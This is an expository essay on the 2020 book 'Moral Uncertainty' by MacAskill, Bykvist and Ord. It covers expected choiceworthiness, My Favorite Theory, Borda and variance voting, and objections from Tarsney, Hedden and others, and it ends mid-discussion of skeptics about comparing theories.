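# MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's Moral Uncertainty (2020) and the maximizing of expected choiceworthiness

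## The question, and the case for maximizing expected choiceworthiness

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is about how people should act when they do not know which moral view is correct. Most of its chapters draw on MacAskill's Oxford thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), which Bykvist and John Broome supervised. Moral uncertainty, as the authors use the term, remains even when a person knows all the relevant facts. Their opening example is Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she has a duty to buy them, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

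MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's default answer is that the person should choose the option with the highest weighted average. For each option, they weight the strength of the reasons in its favor on each moral theory by how likely that theory is to be true, then add up the results. They call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Much of the book concerns cases in which nobody can compute such an average.

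Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem centuries ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which MacAskill co-wrote, contrasts the Jansenists, who wanted people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, with the more permissive Jesuits. Interest revived in the late twentieth century, partly through the ethics of abortion, but early writers were pessimistic. James Hudson, in *Subjectivization in Ethics* (1989), thought that an agent could not compare units of value across theories, so hedging between them was impossible. Edward Gracely, in *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories* (1996), called the attempt to weigh them "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" and advised people to follow whichever theory was most likely to be right. Ted Lockhart defended an expectational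 approach in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the only modern book on the subject before 2020, but doubts about comparison persisted. MacAskill and colleagues report that Derek Parfit, to whom they dedicate their book, called the problem "fatal".

None of this would matter much if people could reasonably be sure of one moral view, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think they rarely can. Ethics is difficult, and thoughtful people who have read the same arguments disagree about it. People also tend to be overconfident. In the psychological research that the book cites, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can score moral beliefs in that way, so applying this finding to ethics is an inference, though a fairly modest one.

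### Terms and scales

A person's credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a theory. An option is permissible on that theory if no available alternative is more choiceworthy. MacAskill and colleagues reserve the word "appropriate" for the verdict that takes all of a person's moral credences into account. An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with those credences and the same options would choose it.

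Moral theories differ in how much structure they provide. An ordinal theory only ranks options. Any set of numbers that preserves the order represents it equally well, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 900. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that Kant's ethics is ordinal. On their reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no fact about which gap is wider.

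An interval-scale theory also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps in choiceworthiness between options. If CW is one numerical representation of such a theory, then k·CW + c is another, for any constant c and any positive k, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. Choices under risk can reveal these relative sizes. Suppose that, on some form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving two others. Then the gap between saving nobody and saving one person equals the gap between saving one and saving two.

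Averaging across theories also requires an intertheoretic comparison, which means the person must be able to relate the size of a gap in choiceworthiness on one theory to the size of a gap on another. Two interval-scale theories can lack any such relation. For example, killing one person to save fifty is wrong according to a theory of rights, and refusing to do so is wrong according to utilitarianism, but it is hard to tell under which theory the stakes are higher.

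MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call their account information-sensitive because the decision rule depends on which of these structures the theories have. They use MEC when all the theories have interval scales and share a unit, and methods modeled on voting when the theories only rank options or have no common unit.

### Susan's drug

Some cases suggest that moral doubts should affect choices. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she is not sure. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so ordering the foie gras seems a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter.

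A harder case adapts an example about factual uncertainty that Frank Jackson devised in 1991. In the original, a doctor can choose among three drugs. One of the first two would cure the patient and the other would kill him, with even odds as to which, while the third is certain to bring an almost complete cure. She should give the third, although she knows that one of the others would do better. In the moral version, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne at a welfare level of 50, or restore Charlotte to 100. If Susan splits it, each patient survives at 49. Susan is certain that welfare simply adds up, but her credence is evenly divided between the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and the view that it matters as much as human welfare.

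MacAskill writes the rule as

EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. For splitting the drug, the sum is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98, or 73.5.

| Option | Choiceworthiness if chimpanzee welfare has no value | Choiceworthiness if it has full value | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
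| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

So Susan should split the drug, even though she knows this is slightly wrong on both views. Each of the other options risks a grave wrong to avoid a slight one. Splitting is best as long as her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts is between about 2% and 96%.

The figures assume that a unit of Anne's welfare matters equally on both views. At even credence, though, splitting would still have the highest expected choiceworthiness if every number in the full-value column were divided by forty or multiplied by twenty. A rough intertheoretic comparison is therefore enough for Susan, though it would not be for someone whose options were more closely matched.

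MacAskill and colleagues also use Susan's case to clarify the question itself. Jacob Ross asked in 2006 which ethical theories a person should accept, where accepting a theory means aiming to do whatever is best according to it. Susan should accept neither of her theories in this sense. The "ought" in "Susan ought to split the drug" also cannot be the ordinary moral one, because she is certain that she morally ought not to split it.

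### My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option

Gracely's advice, which *Moral Uncertainty* calls My Favorite Theory, is to do what is permissible on the theory in which one has most credence. It has the advantage of needing no comparison between theories. Two of its defects can be repaired. First, a person with equal credence in a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view might follow the pro-life view on Wednesday and sabotage an abortion clinic, then follow the pro-choice view on Thursday and punish himself for it. Second, if two options are permissible on the favorite theory but one of them is wrong on a less likely theory, the rule gives no reason to avoid that one.

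Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fixed both problems in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). When theories are tied as the most credible, the person must follow one that she has not violated more recently than the others. When her favorite theory leaves the matter open, she follows the next most credible theory that settles it.

The authors think My Favorite Theory has a deeper problem, which is that its verdicts depend on how someone divides up moral views. Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view, and she can kill one person to save ten. Under My Favorite Theory, she should kill. Then she learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different versions, and she gives each 30%. Both versions still favor killing, but the non-consequentialist view now has the largest single share of her credence, so the verdict flips.

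Gustafsson and Torpman therefore need a principled way to count theories. They treat two theories as one only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which the theories differ. This removes the arbitrariness, but it can leave each theory with very little credence. Suppose Tracy is choosing between a larger total benefit that is shared unequally and a slightly smaller one that is shared equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism. The other 98% goes to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she is unsure how much more and has 1% credence in each of 98 versions. All 98 favor the equal distribution here, but they count as separate theories because they differ in a few rare cases elsewhere. Utilitarianism is therefore Tracy's favorite theory, and she must choose the unequal distribution even though she is 98%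 sure it is wrong.

Gustafsson later suggested a coarser rule, building on an idea of Christian Tarsney's. It groups theories that are comparable with one another, picks the group with the most total credence, and maximizes expected choiceworthiness within it. MacAskill and colleagues answer that Tracy's problem returns if none of her theories are comparable. This reply is weak, because versions of prioritarianism that differ only in a weighting function are among the most likely candidates for comparison. MacAskill and Ord themselves treat very similar theories as an easy case in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). Tracy's prioritarian views together hold 98% of her credence, so if she groups them, she chooses equality. The coarser rule is therefore better than MacAskill and colleagues allow, although it still disregards every theory outside the winning group. Gustafsson has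 since given up My Favorite Theory for a different reason, concerning sequences of choices.

The obvious alternative is My Favorite Option, which is to choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. It gives the right answer for Tracy, and its answers don't change when a theory is split into versions, but it cannot hedge. Suppose a person is 51% confident that animals of some species have no moral standing, and an act would slightly benefit a human being but do massive harm to those animals. My Favorite Option requires the act because it is more likely right than wrong, despite a 49% chance that it is gravely wrong. Susan's case is an even stronger objection. Splitting the drug has no chance of being permissible, so neither My Favorite Option nor My Favorite Theory could ever lead her to it.

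MacAskill and Ord have another argument against My Favorite Option. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, which rank four options differently:

| Theory | Ursula's credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

She starts with A and trades it for B, which is better on two of the three theories. For the same reason, she then trades B for C and C for A′, which is worse than A on every theory. Foreseeing the trades would not protect her from the persistent trader MacAskill describes, who repeats each offer. He considers this a problem for the rule but does not call it fatal. The argument does not reappear in the book's case against My Favorite Option in chapter 2, where the main objection is that the rule fails to hedge. The authors concede there that their own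 full account can produce intransitive choices across situations.

### The analogy with factual uncertainty

Even if stakes matter, it doesn't follow that a person should multiply them by credences and add the results. For that step, MacAskill and colleagues appeal to how people should handle uncertainty about facts. The standard theory there is expected utility theory, which has the same form, and nobody switches decision theories when the subject changes from biology to something else. They argue that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality alone.

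People can have credences in moral theories even if moral truths, unlike facts about the weather, are necessary, so that utilitarianism could not have been false if it is true. Mathematical truths are necessary too, and someone who has not worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should still have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1 and so leaves no room for such a credence. They leave this problem to others, which is reasonable because it also arises for uncertainty about mathematics.

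In their other example, Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she might have to work hard to find out which she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, and that does seem absurd.

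The examples support a narrower conclusion than MEC, namely that we should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, whatever the right theory of factual uncertainty may be. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this. They would give bad outcomes extra weight under moral uncertainty too if Lara Buchak is right that rational people may do so under factual uncertainty.

Both examples also hold the stakes fixed. The bet on π pays in dollars, and eating a person is equally wrong whatever the source of Sophie's doubt. But when someone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory of rights, the two theories disagree about the stakes themselves and may have no common unit. So the analogy is persuasive where theories share a scale, which *Moral Uncertainty* makes a condition for applying MEC, but it doesn't show how often they do.

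Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, raises a different objection. Decision theory ordinarily concerns what a person should do given her own aims, but the numbers in MEC come entirely from moral theories. Makins imagines a lottery winner with 40% credence in an impartial theory that scores giving to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to family at 10, and 60% credence in a theory that scores them at 40 and 60. The charity wins by 424 to 40, although the winner thinks that giving to family is probably right. Makins proposes that the winner instead ask how much she would want each option on the supposition that a given theory is true. Her desires then supply a common scale, so a theory with enormous numbers no longer automatically outweighs the others. The drawback is that someone who cares little about morality may rationally give it little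 weight. MacAskill and colleagues already concede this about people who are not fully conscientious, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

### Objections to the whole project

Brian Weatherson, in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), and Elizabeth Harman, in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true morality and perhaps on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her credences in moral theories. MacAskill and Ord object that both critics target a claim about what a person morally ought to do, whereas most defenders meant what she rationally ought to do. The book tries to answer the critics on both readings.

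Weatherson's main objection is that it is fetishistic to adjust one's conduct to the probability that an act is wrong. A good person, he argues, cares about her friends, her promises and the suffering of others. Someone who adjusts her conduct in this way seems to care about rightness as such, whatever it consists in, which looks odd. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it is possible, and admirable, to care both about rightness and about these particular things. They think a person would be deficient if she cared only about rightness or if she didn't care whether her acts were wrong, and that coming to see an act as wrong ought to change what she cares about.

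They add a case in which the agent has nothing except rightness to care about. She must press one of two buttons and knows only that the first is right on both of her theories, while the second is right on one theory and wrong on the other. Pressing the first button is plainly sensible. They also use a concession from Weatherson, who allows that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. Then someone who is unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice already has a reason to choose the act that expresses only compassion, so moral uncertainty still affects her choice through more specific concepts.

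These replies show that a conscientious person faces a real question about what is rational, but they are less convincing about how her concerns fit together. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume that her concern for particular things, such as a chimpanzee's suffering, will track her concern for avoiding wrongdoing. A critic could answer that this gives rightness as such the controlling role that originally seemed objectionable.

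The regress objection is that uncertainty need not stop at moral theories. A person may be unsure how to deal with moral uncertainty, then unsure how to deal with that, and so on. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that someone who can doubt any given level cannot necessarily doubt all of them at once, and that human beings quickly run out of levels. They sketch a rule on which a person goes up to the first level at which they are not uncertain and follows the theory they find there. They admit that this rule gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level.

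The rule also applies to people who doubt it, so critics can ask why the true morality could not bind people in the same way, whatever they believe, without the extra levels. MacAskill and colleagues answer that every view involves norms of this kind. Even "deal with uncertainty as you see fit" applies to people who reject it. The regress is therefore equally a problem for both sides, and the choice between them depends on cases, where MacAskill and colleagues are stronger. Suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self saying what she will believe about chimpanzees after long reflection. Buying it before she acts seems wise. Yet on either of her theories, she should give the whole vial to the right patient and keep the $5, so the view that she should simply do what is right cannot explain why she should buy the letter.

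Harman objects that if moral beliefs affect what people ought to do, then a sincere fanatic is excused from blame. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty alone excuses nobody, including Hitler. But they think Susan is blameless, because she has weighed all the evidence available to her and is trying to avoid a grave wrong. Harman would say that a false moral belief is itself a failure to care about what matters. The authors reply that nobody can expect more of a person than her best effort to find out what is right.

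Weatherson also argues from a case about self-interest. Bob could stop at a gallery on his way home, but he would not enjoy the art. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that seeing beautiful things is good for him even when he doesn't enjoy them. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he goes straight home. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that a visit takes time that Bob could enjoy spending elsewhere. If he instead had two equally long and easy routes home, and one went past fine buildings, taking that one does seem right.

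In 2016, Brian Hedden returned to Hudson's worry, setting aside motives and blame. He argues that any rule that takes moral credences into account must compare value across theories, and he believes that nobody can do this. This is a serious objection to MEC, because Susan's 73.5 makes sense only if the two views of chimpanzee welfare share a unit. It would count against every rule that uses moral credences only if there were no reasonable way to weigh theories without a shared unit.

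## Voting methods for theories that only rank options or share no scale

Work on such a method goes back to MacAskill's 2010 Oxford BPhil thesis. His 2014 doctoral thesis has two chapters on it, one about theories that only rank options and one called "Variance Voting". A paper in *Mind* followed in 2016, and chapters 3 and 4 of the book contain the fullest version. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that one rule must cover every case. Ross, for instance, thought that if theories were incomparable, people would have no rational basis for choosing among most of their options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's information-sensitive account rejects the assumption that a single rule must cover every case.

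### Why averaging breaks down

An average is meaningful only if the differences between the numbers are meaningful. If Kant's ethics only ranks options, any average that included it would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent that ranking.

Choices under risk can reveal how much more choiceworthy one option is than another under utilitarianism, but this method works only for theories that meet certain conditions. For any three options ranked in order, for example, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as choiceworthy as the middle one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Kant's ethics violates this condition. Other non-consequentialist theories may also violate the axioms of expected utility theory, because they are designed to match common-sense intuitions that conflict with those axioms.

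The unit of an interval-scale theory is arbitrary, yet multiplying all the theory's numbers by ten would increase its influence on the average tenfold. Agreement between two theories doesn't always fix the unit. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving two people in the same situation is twice as good as saving one, but if saving one person is the common measure, the ratio between the theories' units depends on who is saved. Suppose that a drug would give each patient nine more years, and that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a patient aged 16, the drug is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16, or 1, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. For a patient aged 64, the drug is worth 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

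### Theories as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Economists have long had trouble comparing one person's utility with another's, and since Amartya Sen's work around 1970 they have studied which rules remain usable when such comparisons are impossible. MacAskill and colleagues borrow this approach, with moral theories in place of people and MEC in place of utilitarianism. When all the theories only rank options, the nearest counterpart in social choice is voting.

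The analogy with voting is imperfect in two ways. Voters usually count equally, whereas a person should weight each theory by her credence in it. Social choice theorists also tend to assume that every voter supplies the same kind of information, whereas one person may have credence in both ordinal and interval-scale theories.

In the book's main example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, with much less risk of a riot.

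| Theory | Julia's credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option both imply that she should convict. But convicting is the worst option on theories in which she has a combined credence of 65%. A retrial is almost as likely to be the best option, and it is at least second best on every theory.

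The Borda Rule takes the whole ranking into account. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of available options that the theory ranks below it minus the number that it ranks above it. Julia multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. When no theory has ties, counting only the options below gives the same order and simpler sums:

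- **Convict (A):** 35 × 2 = 70
- **Retrial (B):** 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134
- **Acquit (C):** 34 × 1 + 31 × 2 = 96

So Julia should order a retrial, which seems right.

### Updating Consistency

Many voting theorists would reach the same verdict by comparing the options in pairs. A retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. Condorcet extensions are voting methods that always elect the option that beats every other in pairwise contests, when there is one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call them the gold standard for elections but reject them for moral uncertainty.

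Their reason is a condition they call Updating Consistency. Suppose that A is more appropriate than B, and that some theory also ranks A above B. If a person's credence in that theory rises and her other credences shrink in proportion, A should still be more appropriate than B. To show how Condorcet extensions fail this condition, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Jane, a military commander who must get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go ahead without a first strike (C), or arm her soldiers much more heavily (D).

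| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

One simple Condorcet extension, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. At first that is D, which loses to C by 10 to 6. Then Jane hears arguments for thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, and her credence in it rises. The method now picks B, whose worst defeat is only 11 to 9. Her higher credence in the theory has therefore moved the choice from D to B, which the theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet extension can fail in this way.

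If every theory only ranks the options, raising credence in one theory and lowering the others proportionally cannot make the Borda Rule switch to an option that the favored theory ranks below the old winner. Each option's new total is a weighted average of its old total and its score on that theory, so an option that was ahead of another on both stays ahead. In Jane's case, where the favored theory is thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, the Borda winner changes from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

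Besides the Borda Rule, other rules that award points for position also satisfy Updating Consistency, including My Favorite Option, which awards points only for first place. MacAskill and colleagues therefore add two conditions. A higher place must always earn more points, and if, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be better than the other, all the options must be equally appropriate. H. P. Young showed in 1974 that, among rules of this type, only the Borda Rule meets the second condition.

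That condition is questionable. Suppose a person has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A. She might reasonably prefer B, since it is worst on neither theory, but the Borda Rule declares a tie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that MEC is neutral about risk, so a rule for ordinal theories should be too. I find this unconvincing as an independent argument, since risk neutrality requires B to lie exactly halfway between A and C, and an ordinal theory doesn't specify how far apart the options are.

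### Variance voting

The Borda Rule can also handle interval-scale theories that share no unit, but it ignores what they imply about how much better one option is than another. In another of the book's examples, a person has 50% credence in each of two such theories. The last three columns show the result of putting both theories on a common scale by the book's method.

| Option | T1 | T2 | T1 rescaled | T2 rescaled | Average of rescaled scores |
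|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

The raw averages are 5, 49.5 and 50, so C wins, but only because T2's numbers happen to be larger. The Borda Rule produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly as good as the best option on both theories. Variance voting picks B. For each theory, the person subtracts the mean score from each option's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. This gives every theory the same variance (the square of the standard deviation) before she applies MEC.

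Lockhart proposed a simpler rule in 2000, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It treats the best available option as equally right on every theory, and the worst as equally wrong. Here it would shrink T2's scores to 0, 9 and 10, so B would win again. Andrew Sepielli objected that equalizing the range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. He also thought Lockhart's appeal to fairness made no sense, because nobody can be unfair to a theory.

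MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that fairness cannot show how theories really compare. But where there is no fact about how theories compare, they think a decision rule should follow a principle of "equal say" and not favor one theory over another. The way a person matches two theories' units can violate this principle. For example, if she matches the units of total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism settles almost every real decision about population, whereas average utilitarianism settles almost all of them if she uses a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

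MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that theories do not get equal say when the range from worst option to best is made the same for each. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into two classes, right and wrong, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. If the ranges are equal, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie must not lie to a murderer to save her family, then, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%. Making the variances equal instead shrinks the absolutist theory's range, because so many of its options are at the extremes.

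This example equalizes ranges over all possible decisions, whereas Lockhart's principle equalizes them within each decision. If Sophie's only options are to lie or not to lie, his principle gives both theories the same gap between the two options, so her 99% credence in utilitarianism decides the matter. With three options, switching from equal ranges to equal variances changes the relative weight of two theories by at most about 15%. The fault is serious for Lockhart's own version only when there are many options.

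The book also offers two general arguments for variance, based on proofs in an unpublished manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score all options equally lie along a diagonal line and have no influence on any choice, so a theory's distance from that line is a natural measure of its influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories at equal distances have equal variances. The argument assumes straight-line distance. Adding up the absolute differences between scores instead would equalize a different statistic.

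The second argument, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find more compelling, adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that a person's vote will decide an election. They measure a theory's say by how much a tiny increase in credence in it raises the expected choiceworthiness of the decision, according to that theory. They consider a tiny increase because theories differ in credence, and they measure the gain in choiceworthiness because some decisions matter more than others. Theories have equal say if this gain is the same for all of them, starting from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided. The gain depends on the theory's unit, so they also require the same rescaling for measuring say as for making choices. Only giving all theories equal variance meets both requirements.

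### Splitting and removing options

The results of both voting methods depend on how a person counts her options. Suppose a runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie diverts it with a switch, killing one, or pushes a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options, from best to worst, as switch, push, do nothing. She has 30% in a simple Kantianism that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal, and 30% in another version that ranks them do nothing, switch, push. The Borda totals are 50 for the switch, 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing. But if she can flick the switch either left or right, and counts these as two options, doing nothing rises to 60 and wins. Variance voting has the same problem, because duplicating an option changes each theory's variance.

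*Moral Uncertainty* adopts Cotton-Barratt's suggestion of a measure that assigns each option a size. As MacAskill told Muehlhauser (2014) in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it left-handed at 3 p.m. A Borda score then becomes the total size of the options below minus the total size of those above. If Sophie's three options each have size 1/3, flicking the switch wins whether or not it is split into two ways of flicking it, because the two share its third. A measure also lets both methods handle infinitely many options.

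Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural measure would keep the results from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports him. The switch wins only if pushing the man takes up more than two-sevenths of the space. If it takes up a quarter, doing nothing wins, although pushing is the worst of the three options on the Borda Rule either way. The measure therefore solves the problem of splitting, but the book gives no method for deciding how large each option is.

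Removing an option can change the winner too. Jason is hiring for a sales job and has 30% credence in ranking the candidates A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A, and 40% in C, A, B. The Borda Rule favors C, with 110 points to 100 for A and 90 for B. If A drops out, B beats C by 60 to 40. Social choice theorists know this weakness well. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to near-duplicates and to options that are worse for everyone than some other option.

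MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are unsure how much this matters. They doubt that it exposes people to exploitation by traders, and theories cannot misreport their rankings as voters can. But MacAskill gave Muehlhauser a further reason for concern, which these replies do not address. A person with such preferences should spend resources finding out whether an option is available even when she knows she will not take it. Jason, for example, would need to learn whether A is still available, even though he will not hire A.

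Jason could avoid this by scoring candidates against all conceivable options (a Broad approach) instead of only the available ones (a Narrow approach). But nobody knows how an option ranks among everything conceivable. The Broad approach can also choose an option that is 99% likely to be worse than the alternative, if the two are close together in one theory's full ranking and far apart in another's. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that this looked like "faking" cardinality. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer Narrow methods, partly because people can use them and they help with incomparability within a theory.

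Irrelevant options can also distort narrow variance voting. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney imagines ten options, one of which is terrible on all ten of a person's theories. On five theories, its shortfall is about ten times that of the next worst option, and on the other five it is about ten billion times as large. Equalizing the variances leaves the second five with almost no influence on the choice among the nine reasonable options, merely because they rate an option that nobody would choose as far worse.

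Tarsney's other objection is that the Borda Rule does not take ordinal theories seriously. The rule treats every step in a ranking as equal, which Tarsney argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) is arbitrary unless "hidden" cardinal values lie beneath the ranking. MacAskill and colleagues answer that Borda scores are a device for making decisions and do not represent choiceworthiness. That is a fair answer to the charge that the rule misdescribes the theories, but it does not explain why adding an option between two others should widen the gap between their scores. The widening would make sense if the scores were evidence of hidden values.

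Tarsney proposes replacing the Borda Rule with the McKelvey uncovered set. Roughly, this excludes an option only if some rival beats it head to head and does at least as well against every other option. The method needs no measure and does not assign gaps between options that a theory only ranks, but it is often less decisive. It would allow Jason to hire any of the three candidates, whereas MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think C is obviously the right choice.

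### Mixed cases

Most people will have credence in several kinds of theory at once. MacAskill's 2010 thesis defended something close to a multi-step procedure. A person first applies MEC within each group of comparable theories, then combines the results with any incomparable interval-scale theories by variance voting, and finally brings in the ordinal theories with the Borda Rule. An example based on a suggestion by Cotton-Barratt counts against this:

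| Theory | Credence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| T1, ordinal | 4/9 | A is best, then B, then C |
| T2, comparable with T3 | 2/9 | A = 20, B = 10, C = 0 |
| T3, comparable with T2 | 3/9 | A = 0, B = 10, C = 20 |

The first step combines T2 and T3 into a single ranking that puts C first and has 5/9 of the credence, so it outvotes T1. If the person then loses all her credence in T2, T1 has 4/7 of her credence and T3 has 3/7, so A wins instead. A wins because she lost credence in a theory that ranks A first, which violates Updating Consistency.

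MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore "very tentatively" endorse a one-step procedure. It converts ordinal rankings into Borda scores, gives these the same variance as each incomparable interval-scale theory, and averages the scores from all theories, weighted by credence. Comparable theories stay on their common scale, and the procedure equalizes their variance as a group. In the example above, A wins both before and after the change. This procedure extends MEC, although MacAskill had at first thought that ordinal and incomparable theories were reasons to reject it as a general account.

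Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord that even this procedure can violate Updating Consistency when a person is also unsure about the facts. They respond by averaging over moral theories and factual possibilities together. The drawback is that they must override any moral theory that includes its own rule for handling risk, such as one on which people should make the worst possible outcome as good as they can.

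Tarsney later found a violation that involves only moral uncertainty:

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, comparable with T2 | 3/10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10⁹ |
| T2, comparable with T1 | 4/10 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3, not comparable with either | 3/10 | 3/7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first, T1's enormous penalty for C raises the variance of the whole group, so T1 and T2 have almost no influence on the choice between A and B, and B wins. A wins once the person gives up T1, even though T1 ranks A first.

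This is a serious problem for the book's argument, because MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call Updating Consistency a necessary condition for any theory of moral uncertainty and reject the multi-step procedure for violating it. Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible account can satisfy it in general. He tentatively prefers a two-stage method, which first combines the theories that call for the same rule and then combines the results using only the structure that all theories share. If he is right, Updating Consistency gives little reason to prefer a one-step procedure to a multi-step one and is a weaker reason to reject Condorcet methods, although the Borda Rule still has the advantage when every theory is merely ordinal.

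## The 2020 book on comparing theories, practical ethics and moral information

The need for variance voting depends on how often moral theories lack a common scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote chapter 5 to defending comparisons between theories against skeptics who think a common scale is nearly always missing. Much of their later discussion of meat, abortion and charity depends on such comparisons, because a person cannot weigh moral risks without some idea of how much is at stake on each view.

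### Why skeptics doubt comparison

Skeptics often point to closely related theories that ought to be easy to compare, such as utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Matching these two theories' units by the value of saving a life gives a rate of 9 to 1 for patients aged 16 but about 16.5 to 1 for patients aged 64 (the book rounds this to 18).

Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion times the original average, while average happiness would fall by only half that average. Someone who equates a unit of total happiness with a unit of average happiness must therefore favor the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident that only the average matters. Hedden thinks this is crazy and that other ways of matching the units only change which theory swamps the other.

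A more general objection starts from the fact that an interval-scale theory's unit is arbitrary. If a theory consists only of its ranking of gambles, it makes no sense to ask whether its unit is larger than another theory's.

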